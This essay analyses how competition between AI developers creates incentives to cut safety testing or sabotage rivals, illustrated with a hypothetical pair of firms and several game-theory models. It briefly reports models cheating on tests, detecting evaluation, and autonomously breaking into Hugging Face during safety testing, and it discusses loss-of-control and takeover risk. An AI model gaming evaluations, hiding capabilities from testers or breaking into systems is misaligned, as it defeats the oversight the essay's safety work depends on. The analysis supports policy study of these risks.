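# Cutting corners and sabotaging rivals in the race to build advanced AI: incentives, evidence and ethics

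## What counts as a shortcut, and what counts as sabotage?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states expect a large advantage from building advanced AI first. Competitors can pull ahead by building better systems. They can also save time by doing less to make their own systems safe, which is a shortcut, or damage a rival's project, which is sabotage.

A hypothetical company, Alder, has finished training a new model but has three weeks of safety tests left. Its rival, Birch, will launch a comparable model next week. If Alder completes the tests, Birch will be the only one of the two with a new model on the market for two weeks, and Alder may permanently lose some customers and investors. If Alder launches next week, it will release a model whose dangers it has only partly examined. Someone at Alder might also ask whether the company could delay Birch's launch. Real developers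 face similar decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some model work over safety concerns, days after its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Who is racing, and how close they are

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three champions in the United States and dozens of strong challengers in China. On current test scores, the American three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese challengers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent.

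The American companies are competing in large part for money. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. They needed a steady run of better models to justify those valuations. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Developers have to earn that back while competing for customers with cheaper "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Governments hope for economic and military strength, and some treat the contest as one with a single winner. President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

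The leading AI developers have very similar scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. When it introduced the current version on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored 65 on the same index (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). OpenAI then moved up to second with 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google came third with 61, with its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

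So Google held first place for less than two weeks, a shorter time than Alder's tests. On a separate capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, eight models in succession set a new high between August 2025 and June 2026, about one every six weeks. Six came from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic.

China's distance from the front is harder to pin down because it depends on the measure. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. By this measure, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on December 3. On cybersecurity alone, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may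 fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the gap at possibly up to nine months. A China scholar quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) called the American lead "narrow and fragile". The gap in hardware is much wider. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

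All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a company deciding whether to wait three weeks does not know exactly how advanced its rivals' models are. If it believes the 93-day figure, it would expect the wait to use up nearly a quarter of its lead over China's best downloadable model. It may have no lead over another American developer.

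### The safety work a developer can cut

Most of what remains on Alder's schedule is safety evaluations. These test, usually before release, whether a model can or will do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Good evaluations are slow and expensive. One evaluation company told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that building a harder hacking test responsibly would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to detect when they are being tested, so a clean result from a quick evaluation is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

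Outside organisations do some of the testing, and a developer can cut back much of this work without cancelling any tests. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model instead of weeks, as they used to, and that several groups may have to share one connection with capped use. Their access depends on the developer's goodwill. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR. That may change in the United States, where the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

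A developer reports the results in a system card, which some companies call a model card. It can skip the card, put less in it, or publish it after the model is already in use. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column mainly about Chinese developers, describes an 81-page card from Tencent that includes third-party evaluations, a first for a major Chinese company. The column also cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer.

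Security is less visible. It includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are enough to run the model, from thieves and intruders. Access controls slow down a company's own researchers, so they are an obvious thing to relax when the company is in a hurry. Relaxing them also makes the company an easier target for theft and sabotage.

Other safeguards apply to models that a company uses only internally. They limit which systems the model can reach and monitor what it does there. These safeguards are easy to overlook because no launch date depends on them. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. An incident in July 2026 gives his argument some support. During safety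 testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and Axios reports that they did so autonomously. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, as Hashim and colleagues explain. Alder's three-week wait would therefore not provide three weeks of safety if its engineers were already working with the model every day.

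A shortcut means skipping, shrinking or delaying any of this work, or breaking a rule or promise, to move faster than a rival. Developers often make these promises in a safety framework, their published rules on the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability.

The definition is hard to apply from outside for two reasons. First, outsiders have to guess the company's motive. If Alder dropped a test because every recent model gets nearly full marks on it, making the result worthless, that would save time but would not be a shortcut. An outsider would see only that the testing got shorter. Second, whether work is missing depends on whether it is compared with what the company did last time, what it promised, what the law requires or what its competitors do. A developer that has never published a safety report has cut nothing compared with its own past practice, however badly it compares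 with its competitors.

### Conduct aimed at a rival

Alder's other option is to do something about Birch, which could mean anything from ordinary business to crime. Four questions help to tell these acts apart: whether the act needs consent Alder doesn't have, whether it is legal, whether it damages Birch's project, and whether it works only in secret.

Suppose Alder's engineers find a way to run their model at half the cost, and Birch's customers switch. Birch loses revenue, but this is ordinary competition, because Birch had no right to those customers and Alder did not need its consent. Now suppose Alder offers Birch's head of training twice her salary, and she accepts over Birch's objection. In most places Alder needs only her consent, as long as she leaves Birch's confidential files behind. Her departure might set Birch back by months. A lawful hire can harm a rival more than a burglary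 does, so harm alone cannot determine what counts as sabotage.

Obstruction is hindering a rival by usually lawful means, such as cutting off its access to a product or restricting exports to it. For example, if Birch's programmers write much of their code with Alder's older model, Alder could close their account a week before the launch. Alder would be openly withholding something of its own. States obstruct on a larger scale, as the United States and its allies have done by restricting exports to China of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them.

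In a case of theft, Alder pays a Birch employee to copy the weights of Birch's unreleased model onto a drive. This is illegal and depends on secrecy, but Birch's project continues as before. Birch loses only its exclusive hold on the model. Distillation is a related practice, and whether it counts as theft is disputed. It means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's permission. If Alder distils Birch's model through a paid account, it hasn't broken into any system, but it has probably violated the terms of service.

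Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disrupting a rival's AI project rather than improving one's own. For example, a company might hire an intruder to alter a rival's training data a little at a time, so that the rival's model comes out subtly worse and its staff spend months looking for the fault. Sabotage between companies is illegal nearly everywhere and works best when nobody notices it. Both points are less certain between states, because no common court can readily enforce a verdict, and a government that wants to scare a rival into abandoning a project has reason to reveal that it could wreck it.

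Doubtful cases can be sorted by asking whether Alder would still want to do the same thing if it left Birch's project untouched. It would still want the cheaper model, the new head of training and even the stolen weights, because all of them improve its own work. It would have no reason to corrupt Birch's data, or to hire ten of Birch's engineers and give them nothing to do. Closing Birch's account also fails the test, unless Alder has a separate reason, such as a fear of distillation. Theft is a more serious legal wrong than closing the account or keeping the engineers idle, but those two forms of obstruction share with sabotage the aim of harming the rival.

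### Four terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose Birch also has tests left to run, and each company must decide whether to skip them without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoffs for each outcome, with Alder's first and Birch's second. *T* is the payoff to a company that skips its tests when the other doesn't. It equals the value of the head start minus the harm the company expects to suffer from launching an untested model.

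| | Birch finishes its tests | Birch skips its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder finishes its tests** | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| **Alder skips its tests** | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *T* be 4. If Birch finishes, Alder gets 4 by skipping and 3 by finishing. If Birch skips, Alder gets 1 by skipping and 0 by finishing. Skipping is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a player's best choice whatever the others do. The same holds for Birch, so both skip and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet each company would have got 3 if both had finished. A game in which defecting is the dominant strategy for both players, but both prefer joint restraint to joint defection, is called a prisoner's dilemma.

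Now let *T* be 2, perhaps because an accident with an untested model would do the company more harm. If Birch skips, Alder still does best to skip. But if Birch finishes, Alder gets 3 by finishing and 2 by skipping. Neither choice is dominant any more, and there are two equilibria in which each company settles on one course, one where both finish and one where both skip. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to show restraint if the other does, and to defect otherwise. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

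In the stag hunt, Alder's best choice depends on how likely it thinks Birch is to finish. If Alder puts that probability at *p*, finishing is worth 3*p* to it on average, and skipping is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Finishing is therefore better only when *p* is greater than one half. A believable promise from Birch to finish would be enough to make finishing Alder's best choice too. In the prisoner's dilemma the same promise would make no difference, because Alder does best to skip even when it is certain that Birch will keep its word.

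Real races have more than two players and more than two moves. The political economist Wioletta Dziuda and her co-authors built a model in which each additional firm leads all of them to shift resources from safety to speed, although they might prefer a slower, safer race. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes this as a classic collective-action problem, the many-player counterpart of the prisoner's dilemma. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead to premature releases, but that firms may also hold back to learn from what happens to their rivals' products, an option the table leaves out.

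### Tempting, common or wrong

Three questions need different kinds of evidence: whether Alder would gain by skipping the tests, whether companies like Alder do skip tests, and whether they can be blamed for it. Whether skipping is tempting depends on payoffs and beliefs, which models and experiments can explore. Whether it happens has to be established from documents, testimony, and the dates of tests and releases. Companies don't always act on such a temptation. OpenAI paused in August just after its closest rival had declined to slow down, a situation in which pressing on is the better move in both games above. A company can also cut its tests because it wrongly believes that a distant rival is close.

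A payoff table is a poor guide to whether the act is ethically wrong, because it shows payoffs only for Alder and Birch. Injuries that an untested model might cause other people affect those payoffs only to the extent that they lead to lawsuits, lost customers or bad conscience for the companies.

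## When does competition make it rational to cut safety?

In the table above, Alder's payoff from skipping its tests was *T*, a number picked by hand. Several researchers have built models that calculate the gain from taking a shortcut using more basic quantities, such as the number of competitors, how closely matched they are and how much each minds losing. These models use no data on how companies behave.

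### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

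The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point will seldom change the result. If they range from 0 to 0.1, the team that takes the biggest risks will nearly always win.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

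Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then face the same choice, so there should be a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s*. To find it, suppose Alder lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Alder's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Alder's own victory is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of a rival is worth the difference, *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
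3. Alder had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Alder has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety, because *s* can't exceed 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of *s* = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses *s* = 1/5, and the risk rises to 80%. At any given level of safety, a slightly better score is worth as much to a team with four rivals as to a team with one. But the team with four rivals is less likely to win, so the danger of its own AI matters less to its decision. Lower enmity reduces the risk. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, they choose total safety and the risk falls to zero.

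The teams themselves would be better off if they were all more cautious. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team's payoff is 0.25 in equilibrium and 0.5 if both take every precaution. But if only one team switched to total safety, it would win just one race in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

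### Why a close rival is dangerous

Real developers know something about their own strength and usually about their rivals', so Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for two more cases. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. A team of capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

If every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. Suppose Alder leads Birch by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, Birch has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff then equals that safety level. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Birch will stay behind only if that is at least as good, so Alder has to keep *s* at or below Δ/*e* to hold its lead. With *e* = 1, Alder can choose a safety of 0.9 if its lead is 0.9, but only 0.1 if its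 lead is 0.1. If the teams are tied, neither can take any precautions without giving the other a reason to overtake it.

The table compares the three cases for two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 1/3 |
| Everyone's capability | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 5/12 |

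When capabilities are public, the lead is smaller than 1 in three out of four races, and in those races the leader takes some risk to stay ahead. When capabilities are private, the outcome is very dangerous only if the winner, and therefore every other team, is weak. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close finish.

Armstrong and colleagues call their result "the curse of too much information", but it has exceptions in their model. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. For two teams with enmity and μ both at 0.5, their formulas give a risk of 67% with public information and 78% with private. More teams can also make a race safer. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 1 and μ is 10, going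 from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The danger from a close rival also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In a real race, a slightly weaker team might find the right idea first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for such luck by adding a number *m*, called decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each team is equally likely to win. If it is very large, the model behaves like that of Armstrong and colleagues. By the paper's formula, a team that is 0.1 points ahead wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50.

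In this version, two states are developing a military technology. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. In a less decisive race, a state that sees a close rival gains little by dropping a precaution, so both states quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly. The risk rises in all cases if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

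Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates had narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, the United States spent heavily on speed. It went ahead with its first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which his team had calculated was improbable. In the missile race of the 1950s, the danger came from bad information. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

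These cases are weak evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer decisiveness from how confident people sounded, and the missile case is about how many weapons each side built, not how carefully it built them.

Both models suggest that closely matched AI developers have a strong incentive to cut safety if they believe a small lead will decide the race. Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The top place on the public index changes hands often, so a slight lead in any one month has not decided the race so far. But a company might treat even a small lead as decisive if it expected its next model to speed up its own research so much that rivals could never catch up.

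A distant rival can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analyse how states choose between deploying a technology now and waiting until they have learned to make it safer. A state that is behind and only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a wider gap between rivals lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high.

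### When unsafe developers do well and others copy them

Developers can also change course after seeing which rivals prosper. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, developers share a small benefit from the products they have built so far, and whoever finishes the last round first wins a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, which is greater than 1. (In the models above, *s* stood for safety.) But with probability *p*, an unsafe developer has a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, while its rival loses nothing.

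Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy those that earn more. Some always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

If the prize is large and fairly near, the small benefits and costs of each round hardly matter. The table shows a developer's average earnings per round in that case, with *s* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.6. One unit is what it would earn if both developers were safe.

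| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole 2-unit prize 1.5 times as fast, which raises its value to 3 units. The developer has only a 40% chance of avoiding the setback, so its average payoff is 1.2 units. Two unsafe developers split the prize and average 0.6 units each. With these numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

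The same reasoning works for any *s* and *p*. Two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe developers earn *s*(1 − *p*) each, so both do better if both are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But the practice that spreads more easily is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Against one rival of each kind, a safe developer earns a total of 1 + 0 = 1, and an unsafe one earns 2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*) = 3*s*(1 − *p*). Safe play therefore tends to spread only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

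For *s* = 1.5, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. When *p* lies between them, all developers would earn more if all were safe, yet unsafe play tends to take over. The simulations fit this result. Unsafe play dominated at a risk of 0.6, and safe and copying developers dominated at 0.9. The copying strategy doesn't change either limit, because by the time a developer retaliates, its unsafe rival already has the head start that wins the prize. With five developers in each race, the lower limit stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because one unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize.

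Han and colleagues conclude that when the prize is near, enforcing safety helps only between the two limits. Above the upper limit, developers choose safety anyway. Below the lower limit, a safety rule does harm because developers gain more from the extra speed than they lose from setbacks.

When the prize is far away, the benefits and costs of each round matter more, and regulation can fail in the opposite direction, by making developers too cautious. Suppose each round is worth 4 in total, safety costs each developer 1 and nobody detects unsafe conduct. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − *p*) each, so unsafe play is better for both if *p* is below 0.5. But the copying strategy, which mostly leads to safe play, has the advantage once *p* is above 0.25. When *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take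 more risks, for example by monitoring them less.

I would not carry that advice over to dangerous AI, because "better" in this model refers only to the average earnings of the developers.

The model leaves out harm to users and bystanders. Han and colleagues tested a version in which the safe rival also loses some or all of its earnings in a disaster, but it still leaves out everyone outside the race. The limits for a near prize stayed the same, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. If the losses of people outside the race counted, safety would be the better collective choice at a lower *p*, and a safety rule would do good in some cases where the model shows it doing harm.

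### Firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to end in a catastrophe, which would hurt every firm no matter which one caused it. As mentioned earlier, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. If the industry's total resources are fixed, AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

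When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects a loss. Suppose five equal firms compete for a prize worth 10, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 10. Each firm expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10, or −2.8. A firm that quits while the others carry on just as dangerously gives up its share of the prize but still faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it expects −4. Quitting would be better only if it cut the risk to below 28%. Dziuda told UChicago News that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a catastrophe that hits all players equally does not affect the comparison between racing and waiting.

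Limits on computing power always delay AGI, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number. They make AGI safer when it arrives if there are more firms than that, but can make it more dangerous if there are fewer, because firms then have less to spend on safety as well as on speed. Dziuda therefore suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. In the model, a government project that puts safety first would also help, because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious.

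The case for mergers depends heavily on the model. One of the three authors, Polborn, had earlier reached nearly the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which studies players whose risky activity threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the group less reckless, so merging five firms into two would be a mistake.

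The argument for common rules depends less on such details. A firm that slows down alone risks losing the prize, but a rule that slows everyone lowers the shared danger and leaves the firm's chance of winning about the same. Firms may therefore want regulation out of self-interest even if they aren't trying to shut out smaller competitors, as some critics suspect they are. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm can also improve matters on its own by credibly committing to caution, because its rivals then slow down too.

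*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing companies with three that follow a common limit on the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable. The race covers the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. The limit lengthens this period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked scenario, not from measurements, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

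Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, such an agreement can lower the risk but doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

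### Does safety always cost speed?

Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Han, Bueno de Mesquita and their respective colleagues all assume that safety work slows a developer down. This is plausible for Alder's three weeks of tests, but the delay can be long or short. Suppose that full safety lowers a team's score by *k* points instead of one, so its score is *c* − *ks*. Repeating the derivation at the start of this section gives *s* = μ/(*ken*). With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, reducing *k* from 1 to 0.5 takes the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. In this model, reducing *k* does as much good as reducing enmity or the number of teams by the same proportion.

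Some safety work may save time. If skipping three weeks of tests brings a one-in-five chance of a failure that takes 20 weeks to repair, Alder should expect to lose four weeks to save three. It would then run the tests even if it cared only about speed. However, this argument covers only failures that would delay Alder itself, not dangers that would appear years later or mainly hurt other people. Competition should therefore put the most pressure on slow, expensive work whose benefits go to outsiders, and much less on work that also makes the product reliable, a difference that a model with a single level of safety can't represent.

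Going slower is not always safer. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using an existing one. If all the danger came from use, more capable models were no more dangerous, and safety research advanced at a fixed rate per month, a slower race would only expose the world to risky models for longer. Delay helps when researchers learn enough in the extra months to outweigh that exposure.

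The 2013 model also makes the simplifying assumption that teams choose their safety once and can't react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or in society's preparations, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If this risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for the leader to pause until the threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are equilibria, so which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

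Openness between rivals helps in this setting. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that breaks the pause can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, firms that see how close they are can respond only by cutting their precautions. A rule requiring AI developers to reveal their unreleased models could therefore make them more cautious or more reckless. Caution is more likely if they still have time to respond to what they learn, and recklessness is more likely if they believe the next model will settle the race.

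## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The answer matters because in a stag hunt, trust between developers is enough to make restraint their best choice, but in a prisoner's dilemma, only something that changes the payoffs, such as an enforced rule, can do that.

Statements from people in the industry could fit either game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for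 safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

Players in either game would welcome a binding agreement, so these statements don't show which game developers are playing. That depends on what a developer would do if its rivals had already stopped and nobody could punish it for carrying on.

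### RAND's model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries, one of which is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks, without knowing the other's choice. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

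Suppose a country expects its rival to stay at the baseline. By accelerating, it raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. If the rival is already accelerating, the country will have to pay *c* anyway, so it loses nothing by speeding up as well. Acceleration is therefore the dominant strategy when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger than that, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the better chance of being first is worth 16, and a country gets 60 when both stay at the baseline. If *c* is 10, it gets 66 by accelerating alone, so it accelerates. If *c* is 20, it gets only 56 by accelerating alone, so it will stay at the baseline if it trusts its rival to do the same. The report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma,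 but the model allows both games.

Even in the stag hunt, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Abraham and colleagues therefore think the United States and China could cooperate only if they had reliable ways to share information about the risks and verify each other's commitments. Similarly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic believes a meaningful pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped.

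In the model, restraint is never a dominant strategy, because one reckless country creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, along with the assumption that both countries judge the risks alike. The model also leaves out sabotage, which is a possible move in a separate RAND model from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

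### The argument that it is a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, replies to writers who think nobody can stop the race. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that a country without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be helpless if a rival secretly built it and kept it under control. Ash thought deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

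In the essay's model, both sides get zero if neither builds superintelligence. A side that builds it first and keeps control gains *W*, and the other side loses *W*. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *P*, both sides lose *D*. Building while the rival holds back is therefore worth (1 − *P*)*W* − *PD* on average. This is negative when *P* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), making the game a stag hunt. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

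The harm of losing to a rival doesn't appear in this formula, because a side can't lose to a rival that holds back. The philosopher concludes that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still raises the trust each side needs before it holds back. For example, if *W* is 10, *D* is 90, *P* is 20% and the harm of losing is 10, a side does best to hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If the harm of losing is 30, that threshold rises to 62%.

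The essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. That would be enough to make the race a stag hunt if they thought a takeover at least nine times as bad as winning is good, but their estimates don't show how they weigh the two outcomes. One reader replied that a leader might value winning very highly, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

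Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had made a similar argument in TIME in 2023. She compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone can reach them by stepping carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice. She also warned that winning may matter far more to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune than to the public. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. She describes cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents.

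*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, applies the argument to states and calls a stag hunt a "trust dilemma". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes its payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A payoff table for simultaneous choices can't show that effect, because it treats each player's choice as independent of the other's.

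### How both sides can be right

Suppose Alder and Birch each earn 70 if both hold back. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it earns 100 and its rival earns 20. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each earns 60. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and its probability is *p* if one company races and *q* if both do. On average, a company that races alone then earns 100(1 − *p*) and its rival earns 20(1 − *p*), while two racing companies earn 60(1 − *q*) each.

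| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
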